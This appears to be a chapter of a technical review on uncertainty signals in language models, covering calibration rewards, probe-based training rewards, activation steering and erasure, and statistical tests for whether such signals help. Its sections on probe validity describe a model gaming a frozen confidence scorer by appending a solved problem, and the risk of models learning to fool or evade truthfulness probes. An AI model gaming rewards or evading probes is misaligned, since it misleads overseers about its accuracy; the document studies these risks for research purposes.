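A single right or wrong result is a noisy estimate of the probability that an answer is right. If that probability is 70%, the Brier score compares the model's confidence with 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, but never with 0.7. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) use three stages to give the model an estimate of the probability itself.

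First, they sample several answers to each question and convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. From the similarities between these lists they build a matrix, rescaled so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and calculate

S = −Σ λ log λ

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and S is 0. If N answers have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 1/N and S is log N. Unlike semantic entropy, S can reflect partial similarity without sorting answers into groups.

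Next, they use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts S into a probability of error. Finally, they train the model with GRPO to state an uncertainty u close to that probability, t:

R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

If the target is 0.7 and the model outputs 0.3, the reward is 0.6. Any value within 0.05 of the target gets the maximum reward of 0.95. The model's answers stay fixed, so this training can improve its stated uncertainty but not its accuracy.

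The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Method | Calibration error, trivia and search questions | AUROC | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0 | 0.519 | 32.2 | 0.538 |
| Original model, asked to reason | 34.2 | 0.662 | 22.3 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 15.7 | 0.834 | 33.3 | 0.669 |
| Agreement-based reward | 7.2 | 0.815 | 3.2 | 0.667 |

The two rewards were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so the agreement-based reward's advantage is in the level of confidence. In theory the Brier reward leads to the same goal, and more training might have narrowed the gap. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model. Because S depends on agreement, their target can't distinguish a wrong answer that the model always repeats from a right one.

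The same kind of target can train a model to express its uncertainty in words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a method that samples ten answers per question, converts how much they differ in meaning into a confidence level, and trains the model on sentences that express that level.

Training can also make the uncertainty signal more informative. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, trained models to give more varied answers, so that the models would repeat the same error less often and semantic entropy could detect more errors. They report that their detection results match or beat those of the best existing methods.

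Rewarding a model for confidence, by contrast, may weaken the signal that could later have revealed its mistakes. In the sharpening example, with two possible answers, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.29 nats whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

### Rewarding what a probe reads

Checking every claim in a long answer is expensive, even for another model with web search. In February 2026, Prasad, Watts and colleagues, in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to do most of this checking during training. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers. Their system has three parts:

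1. **Detection.** One probe finds the factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. **Retraction or correction.** When the second probe flags a claim, the model reviews it in a separate context. It can keep the claim, retract it, or replace it with a correction.
3. **Reward.** One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. The system multiplies the probe's score by ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic, which the original Gemma model provides.

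Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for all four probes, using web search to check the facts. Computing the rewards with the trained probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

At test time, the system generates 32 responses to each flagged claim and takes a majority vote on whether to retract or correct the claim. From the responses that take the chosen action, it picks the one with the highest probe score and inserts it into the answer. The model then continues writing from there.

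The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Out of every 100 false claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Earlier corrections in the text make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| The model directly corrects or retracts false claims | 13 |

Only the first 10 would remain if a developer used the trained model without the probes. The largest part comes from the model reading its own corrections as it writes. Prasad and colleagues found that the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same detection probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. More than half of the total effect therefore doesn't depend on the training.

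The trained model made nearly as many factual claims per answer as the original. It made 63.4 without inserted corrections and about 59 with them, compared with 63.6 for the original. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Many errors still remained. The detection probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic grading mistakes could have affected both the training and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

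### Whether a probe stays valid

If a model is trained with rewards from a probe on its own activations, it might learn to produce activations that look truthful while still writing false claims. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can then influence the score only through that text.

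A model may still exploit this reward, since some wording might earn a high score without being accurate. Zhao and colleagues observed this when they used a frozen scorer for self-certainty. At around step 100, the model began appending a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. The model did not do this when they calculated self-certainty with the current model instead. However, the declines in later studies show that updating the scorer doesn't make confidence a safe reward.

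The frozen probes in *Features as Rewards* had some protection against gaming that the frozen self-certainty scorer lacked. They were trained on labels about facts, and the separate ratings for readability and relevance would probably have penalised an irrelevant extra problem. Gemini rated a growing share of the model's corrections and retractions as successful as training progressed, so the model was not merely learning to raise its probe scores.

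Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 responses. Success rates were almost the same as with the frozen copy's activations. This suggests that training had not greatly distorted the information the probes use, but the test used only one training run and covered only choosing between responses.

On the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims that the detection probes flagged were false, which makes the probes useful for monitoring. But the training never rewarded the model for avoiding them, so this result doesn't show that a probe would remain reliable if the model had an incentive to evade it.

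Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training could lead the model to exploit the reward probes. The share of successful corrections was still rising when they stopped training at step 360, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would eventually fall, as it did with confidence rewards.

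## How to test whether using the signal helps

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, an uncertainty signal flags 150 of them, and a second attempt at those 150 raises accuracy by 3 points. The signal may have found the questions that needed a second attempt. But a second attempt might help on any question, or the flagged answers might simply be the long ones, which a developer could find by counting words. The gain could also be luck. Each of the three claims about a signal needs its own test:

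| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The signal predicts correctness | Compare its AUROC on new questions with that of length, difficulty and a probe trained on shuffled labels | It ranks answers no better than these do |
| The model acts on the signal | Change or erase the signal inside the model and watch a choice that should depend on it, such as declining | The choice changes no more than with random directions |
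| Using the signal improves results | Compare the system with an equally costly one without the signal, a cheap proxy and a shuffled signal | One of these does just as well |

Refuting a claimed effect requires a confidence interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter, and researchers should set that threshold in advance. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough on its own, because the test may have been too small to detect the effect. For steering on medical questions, Liu set the threshold at 2.5 points in either direction, and the 90% interval for the main vector, from −2.4 to +2.0 points, fell just inside it.

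### Control labels for probes

A probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the model's activations don't contain the answer in a usable form. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels were random, the probe could learn them only by memorising words.

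They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy therefore reveals much less about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank a model's layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

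A useful control for a correctness probe is a second probe trained with the right and wrong labels shuffled among the answers to each question. Each question keeps its accuracy, so the control probe can still learn which questions are hard, but not which answers are right. Any advantage the real probe has over the control must come from information about individual answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same design to control for position. Its probes predict whether activations from a reasoning chain will help a model recover the answer. Activations from early positions help more often. The probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B than that of probes trained on labels shuffled within each position.

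### Three comparisons for a decision rule

A developer can test a decision rule in six steps:

1. Set some questions aside for choosing the signal, the threshold and all other settings, and fix these before running the test questions.
2. Run the system without the signal on every test question. Record whether each answer is right and how many tokens it took.
3. Run the system with the signal on the same questions, and record which ones triggered an action.
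4. Run three comparison systems: one that spends the same number of tokens without the signal, one that uses a cheap proxy and one that uses a shuffled signal.
5. For each pair of systems, count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and test the difference.
6. Repeat the test on another subject and another model.

The equal-compute system shows how much of the gain comes from extra computation. Its total should include the computation needed to produce the signal, such as the extra answers for semantic entropy. It should also use that computation well. For example, when Liu ran the model ten times per question, a plain majority vote was the natural use of the extra runs. In Mallappa's tests of early stopping, generating fewer chains was far more accurate than cutting every chain off at a fixed length, because the cut-off removed long chains that would have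 reached the correct answer. A stopping rule could therefore beat the fixed cut-off and still be worse than generating fewer chains.

Comparing the uncertainty signal with an easy-to-compute proxy shows whether the model's internal information is necessary. Length is the obvious proxy for reasoning chains, and the subject of the question is a good one for deciding when to search or decline to answer. The proxy should trigger as many actions as the signal does, and its threshold should be tuned just as carefully.

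A shuffled signal has the same values as the real one, but assigned to cases at random. With the same threshold it triggers exactly as many actions, so comparing the two signals separates the benefit of acting on the right cases from the benefit of acting at all. Flagged questions may need longer answers than average, so the token counts can still differ, and the report should include both.

How to shuffle depends on the decision. For a vote, researchers should shuffle scores only among the chains for one question, since the vote compares only those. For a rule that does extra work on uncertain steps, the control should pick the same number of steps, from similar positions in the chain. Shuffling within each subject shows whether a search rule can pick out individual questions or only subjects. To test a training signal, researchers can shuffle the rewards among the answers to each question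 and train a second model on them for the same number of steps. If that model improves just as much, the information in the rewards did not cause the improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose the second attempts in the opening example turn 30 wrong answers into right ones and 15 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 15 answers out of 500, or 3 points. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two systems differ:

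χ² = (repaired − broken)² / (repaired + broken) = (30 − 15)² / 45 = 5.0

If second attempts made no difference overall, a changed answer would be equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and a result at least this uneven would occur about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. If second attempts instead repaired 20 answers and broke 12, the gain would be 1.6 points, with χ² = 64/32 = 2.0 and p ≈ 0.16. The interval would then run from −0.6 to 3.8 points, so the rule might be useless or quite good.

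The net gain doesn't show how many answers a rule repairs and how many it breaks. A rule that repairs 100 answers and breaks 85 also gains 3 points, but χ² is only 1.2 and p is about 0.27. It is also worse for anyone who relies on answers that used to be right.

Testing both systems on the same questions makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the accuracies of 70% and 73% came from separate sets of 500 questions, p would be about 0.29 instead of 0.025. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing systems question by question. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for such comparisons, reports that when a test includes several answers to each question, standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

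Suppose that a second attempt at all 500 questions would gain 6.7 points. A shuffled signal that flags 30% of them would gain 0.3 × 6.7 = 2 points on average. Only 1 of the 3 points is due to the signal's information, and the other 2 come from making second attempts. You can calculate the shuffled signal's gain this way, without running it, when each second attempt is independent of the others. If a rule acts several times within one chain, you have to run it with the shuffled signal, because each action changes the text that follows.

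The significant result above doesn't apply to that last point, which needs its own test against the shuffled signal. If the model answers 25 questions correctly only with the real signal and 20 only with the shuffled one, χ² is 25/45 = 0.56 and p is about 0.46. With the same rate of disagreement, a developer would need about 7,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Averaging the results over many shuffles reduces the noise from the shuffle, but not from the choice of questions.

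Some of the repaired and broken answers will also come from ordinary variation between runs. Without any steering, the accuracy of Liu's Llama model ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% across separate runs, even at a temperature of 0.1. A *null test* measures this variation by running the unchanged system twice and counting how many answers differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test and equivalence tests. If two runs of the unchanged system differ on 40 questions, the signal probably didn't cause most of the 45 changes in the example.

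### More runs or more problems

Many reasoning studies use AIME's 30 problems and average many runs because scores vary widely from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), one 70-billion-parameter model's scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70%.

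But averaging removes only one of two kinds of noise. With n problems and K runs of each, the variance of the average gain is

B/n + W/(nK)

where B is how much the true gain varies from problem to problem and W is the random variation from a single run of both systems. More runs shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

Suppose B is 0.04, meaning that the true gain typically differs from the average by 20 points, and W is 0.18. These are the standard errors of the measured gain:

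| Problems | Runs of each | Total runs per system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 8.6 points |
| 30 | 64 | 1,920 | 3.8 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.7 points |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.3 points |

For about the same computation, 500 problems with four runs each give a third of the error of 30 problems with 64 runs.

If a confidence filter makes a model solve one more of a contest's 30 problems every time, 64 runs will measure that 3.3-point gain precisely, but they can't show whether the next contest will include a similar problem. This is the main weakness of the evidence for DeepConf, whose average gain from strict filtering was less than half a problem per contest.

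### Thresholds and coverage

A threshold chosen because it scored best on a set of questions tends to look somewhat better on those questions than it really is. In the worked example, the standard error of the gain is 1.3 points. If a developer tried 20 unrelated, useless rules, the best would appear to gain about 2.5 points by luck. The effect is smaller for 20 thresholds of one signal, because neighbouring thresholds give similar results, but it doesn't disappear.

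Researchers should choose settings, including the strength of a steering vector and the training step at which to stop, on one set of questions and test them on another. This is especially important for the stopping step when training with confidence rewards, because accuracy often rises and then falls.

An evaluation of a rule that lets a model decline to answer also has to include *coverage*, the share of questions the model answers, because a model can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest ones. Liu's correctness probe raised accuracy on the medical test from 66.8% to 72.3% at 60% coverage, or 43.4 right answers and 16.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. Withholding a random 40% of answers would have left 40.1 right and 19.9 wrong, so using the probe to choose which answers to withhold gave 3.3 more right answers per 100 questions.

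Results at a single coverage level can also be misleading. Accuracy was about 72.5% at 70% coverage, slightly higher than at 60%, so the extra 10% of answers withheld by the stricter threshold must have been about 74% correct, better than the ones it kept. A table or curve of accuracy at several coverage levels shows this and lets readers choose a level based on how serious errors are for their use.

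### Controls for steering

Adding a vector in any direction changes the model's computation, so the first control is a set of random vectors of the same size, added at the same layer and tokens. Steering vectors usually outperform these easily. In Ong, Sim and colleagues' *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), random directions changed ratings of a model's behaviour by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. But in Ji and colleagues' experiments on hedging, random vectors produced between a third and three-quarters of the benefit, so researchers need to run the control each time.

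In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control than a random direction. They randomly divide the training examples into two groups and subtract one group's average activations from the other's. The resulting vector contains no information about the target, but it lies in a direction in which real activations vary. A direction drawn at random from thousands of dimensions mostly doesn't, so adding it may have little effect on the model.

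Researchers should also test the reversed vector. If adding and subtracting the vector both raise accuracy, the benefit probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the vector's direction. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved results on tasks unrelated to its target. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the direction mattered.

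Testing also needs to cover more than one steering strength, because a test at one high strength could miss a benefit that exists at a lower one. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the intended behaviour usually became stronger and then weaker, while the text became steadily less coherent. The separation between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector did not usefully predict how well the vector worked (correlation −0.045).

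When steering has no effect, a positive control shows whether the code works. Without one, if steering produces no corrections, as Roy and colleagues found, the vector could simply have been too weak to change anything. As a control, Liu used the same code to steer refusals on 50 borderline requests. Steering towards refusal raised the number of refusals from four to nine at the best setting, while steering towards compliance left it almost unchanged. However, refusal is a much easier target than a correct medical answer, and with only four refusals at the start, the number could not fall much.

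A test of steering should measure the outcome that matters to users, such as whether more answers are right. Higher scores from a correctness probe after steering are not evidence of this. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) reports a similar problem in speech recognition. The study tried to reduce models' errors by moving the activations for one group of speakers towards those for a group with fewer errors. In one test, steering raised the share of recordings that a probe at the next layer assigned to the target group from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate got slightly worse, from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer, the share was about 40% with or without steering, so later layers had undone the change.

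### Damage to other abilities

Steering for one behaviour often changes others. Ong and colleagues measured how steering for each of about 50 behaviours affected all 67 on their list, in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on the four-point scale. They corrected for the number of tests; without that correction, a 5% threshold could produce around 170 false findings among the roughly 3,400 pairs in each model.

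Side effects can also depend on which trait is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two steering vectors is the same whichever one is applied, so it can't predict this difference, and it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Researchers have to measure the damage directly, by testing knowledge, reasoning, fluency and whether the reply addresses the request.

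Those tests should include inputs unlike the ones used to build the vector. When Yang and colleagues switched from English inputs to inputs in four other languages, steering with a difference between averages had the same effect on the target, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale.

Separating wrong answers from unusable ones also helps. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply without a valid answer tag as wrong. Steering Llama-8B to be "educational" reduced its accuracy on general-knowledge questions to 24.7%, but some of that drop may come from broken formatting rather than lost knowledge.

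### Erasing a direction and adding it

Adding a vector tests whether moving activations along a direction can change the model's behavior, while erasing the direction tests whether the model normally relies on the information it encodes. Suppose the activations for two questions have values of 3 and 1 along a confidence direction. Adding 2 to both gives 5 and 3, so the model can still use the difference to distinguish the questions. Erasing the direction sets both values to 0, which removes that difference.

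If a model uses this direction to decide when to decline, erasing it should weaken the link between declining and not knowing the answer. Adding the vector could make the model decline more often even if it never uses the direction to decide, because a large enough push may affect the choice in some other way. If erasing a direction does harm, adding a vector along it won't necessarily help. In Liu's medical experiments, erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy, but adding vectors along it brought no reliable gain.

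In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed erasure as a test of what information a model uses. They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy at detecting a property was not correlated with how much removing that property affected the predictions.

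Erasure needs two controls of its own. One erases the same number of random directions, since any removal may do some harm. The other restores the erased information. If performance doesn't recover, the erasure probably destroyed something else too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) applied both controls to three erasure methods. With the older method, INLP, random erasure did more harm than targeted erasure in two of three cases. This never happened with the two newer methods, which also allowed performance to recover better.

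An erasure that doesn't hurt performance is weaker evidence than one that does, because the model may hold the same information in other directions or recompute it at a later layer.

### Steering compared with prompting

The simplest rival to a steering vector is an instruction in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and make the model include it in a reply. A language model rated the replies from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score was

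3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any rating was 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give nothing. A method therefore can't make up for nonsensical text by mentioning the concept often. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
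| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting the targets and one of the worst for steering the model toward them. The targets were mostly topics, not correctness, but the result shows across hundreds of cases that a method can detect a target well and still steer poorly. Training a direction for both detection and steering closed part of the gap.

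A poor result may also come from a poor choice of vector. *AxBench* found that features from sparse autoencoders steered badly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to select and label such features, and chose a separate steering strength for each one. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting.

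Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to 23 methods and a wider set of side effects, including maths, knowledge, bias and safety. Some newer steering methods produced the target concept more strongly than prompting did, but they all did more damage elsewhere, at least when all side effects had equal weight. On the smaller Gemma model, the strongest method raised the concept rating by 1.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.96 and 0.11 for prompting.

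For correcting errors, the equivalent baseline is telling the model to check its answer, which can also fail. When Liu had the medical model criticise and revise its own reasoning, it corrected 133 wrong answers but made 208 correct ones wrong.

### The protocol applied to published studies

The table applies these tests to one study of each use. Some of the comparisons with random choices are calculations from the published figures.

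| Use | Study | Most informative comparison | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among answers | Fu and colleagues | Strict filtering beat a vote over the same 512 chains by 1.5 points on average | Filtering by length, on many more problems |
| Directing a chain | Yan and colleagues | Extra work on uncertain steps beat the same amount on random steps by 1.7 points | Larger benchmarks, with a paired test |
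| Searching | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | On TriviaQA, the trigger beat searching for a random 28% of questions by 3.3 points | Choosing the uncertainty measure on separate questions |
| Declining | Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o gave 2.4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than if it had declined at random | Declining by topic at the same coverage |
| Changing activations | Liu | Steering brought no reliable gain, although the code could change refusals | More questions, to rule out gains below 2.5 points |
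| Training | *No Free Lunch* | The early gain of Qwen2.5-3B vanished when right answers in the wrong format counted | Rewards shuffled among the answers to each question |
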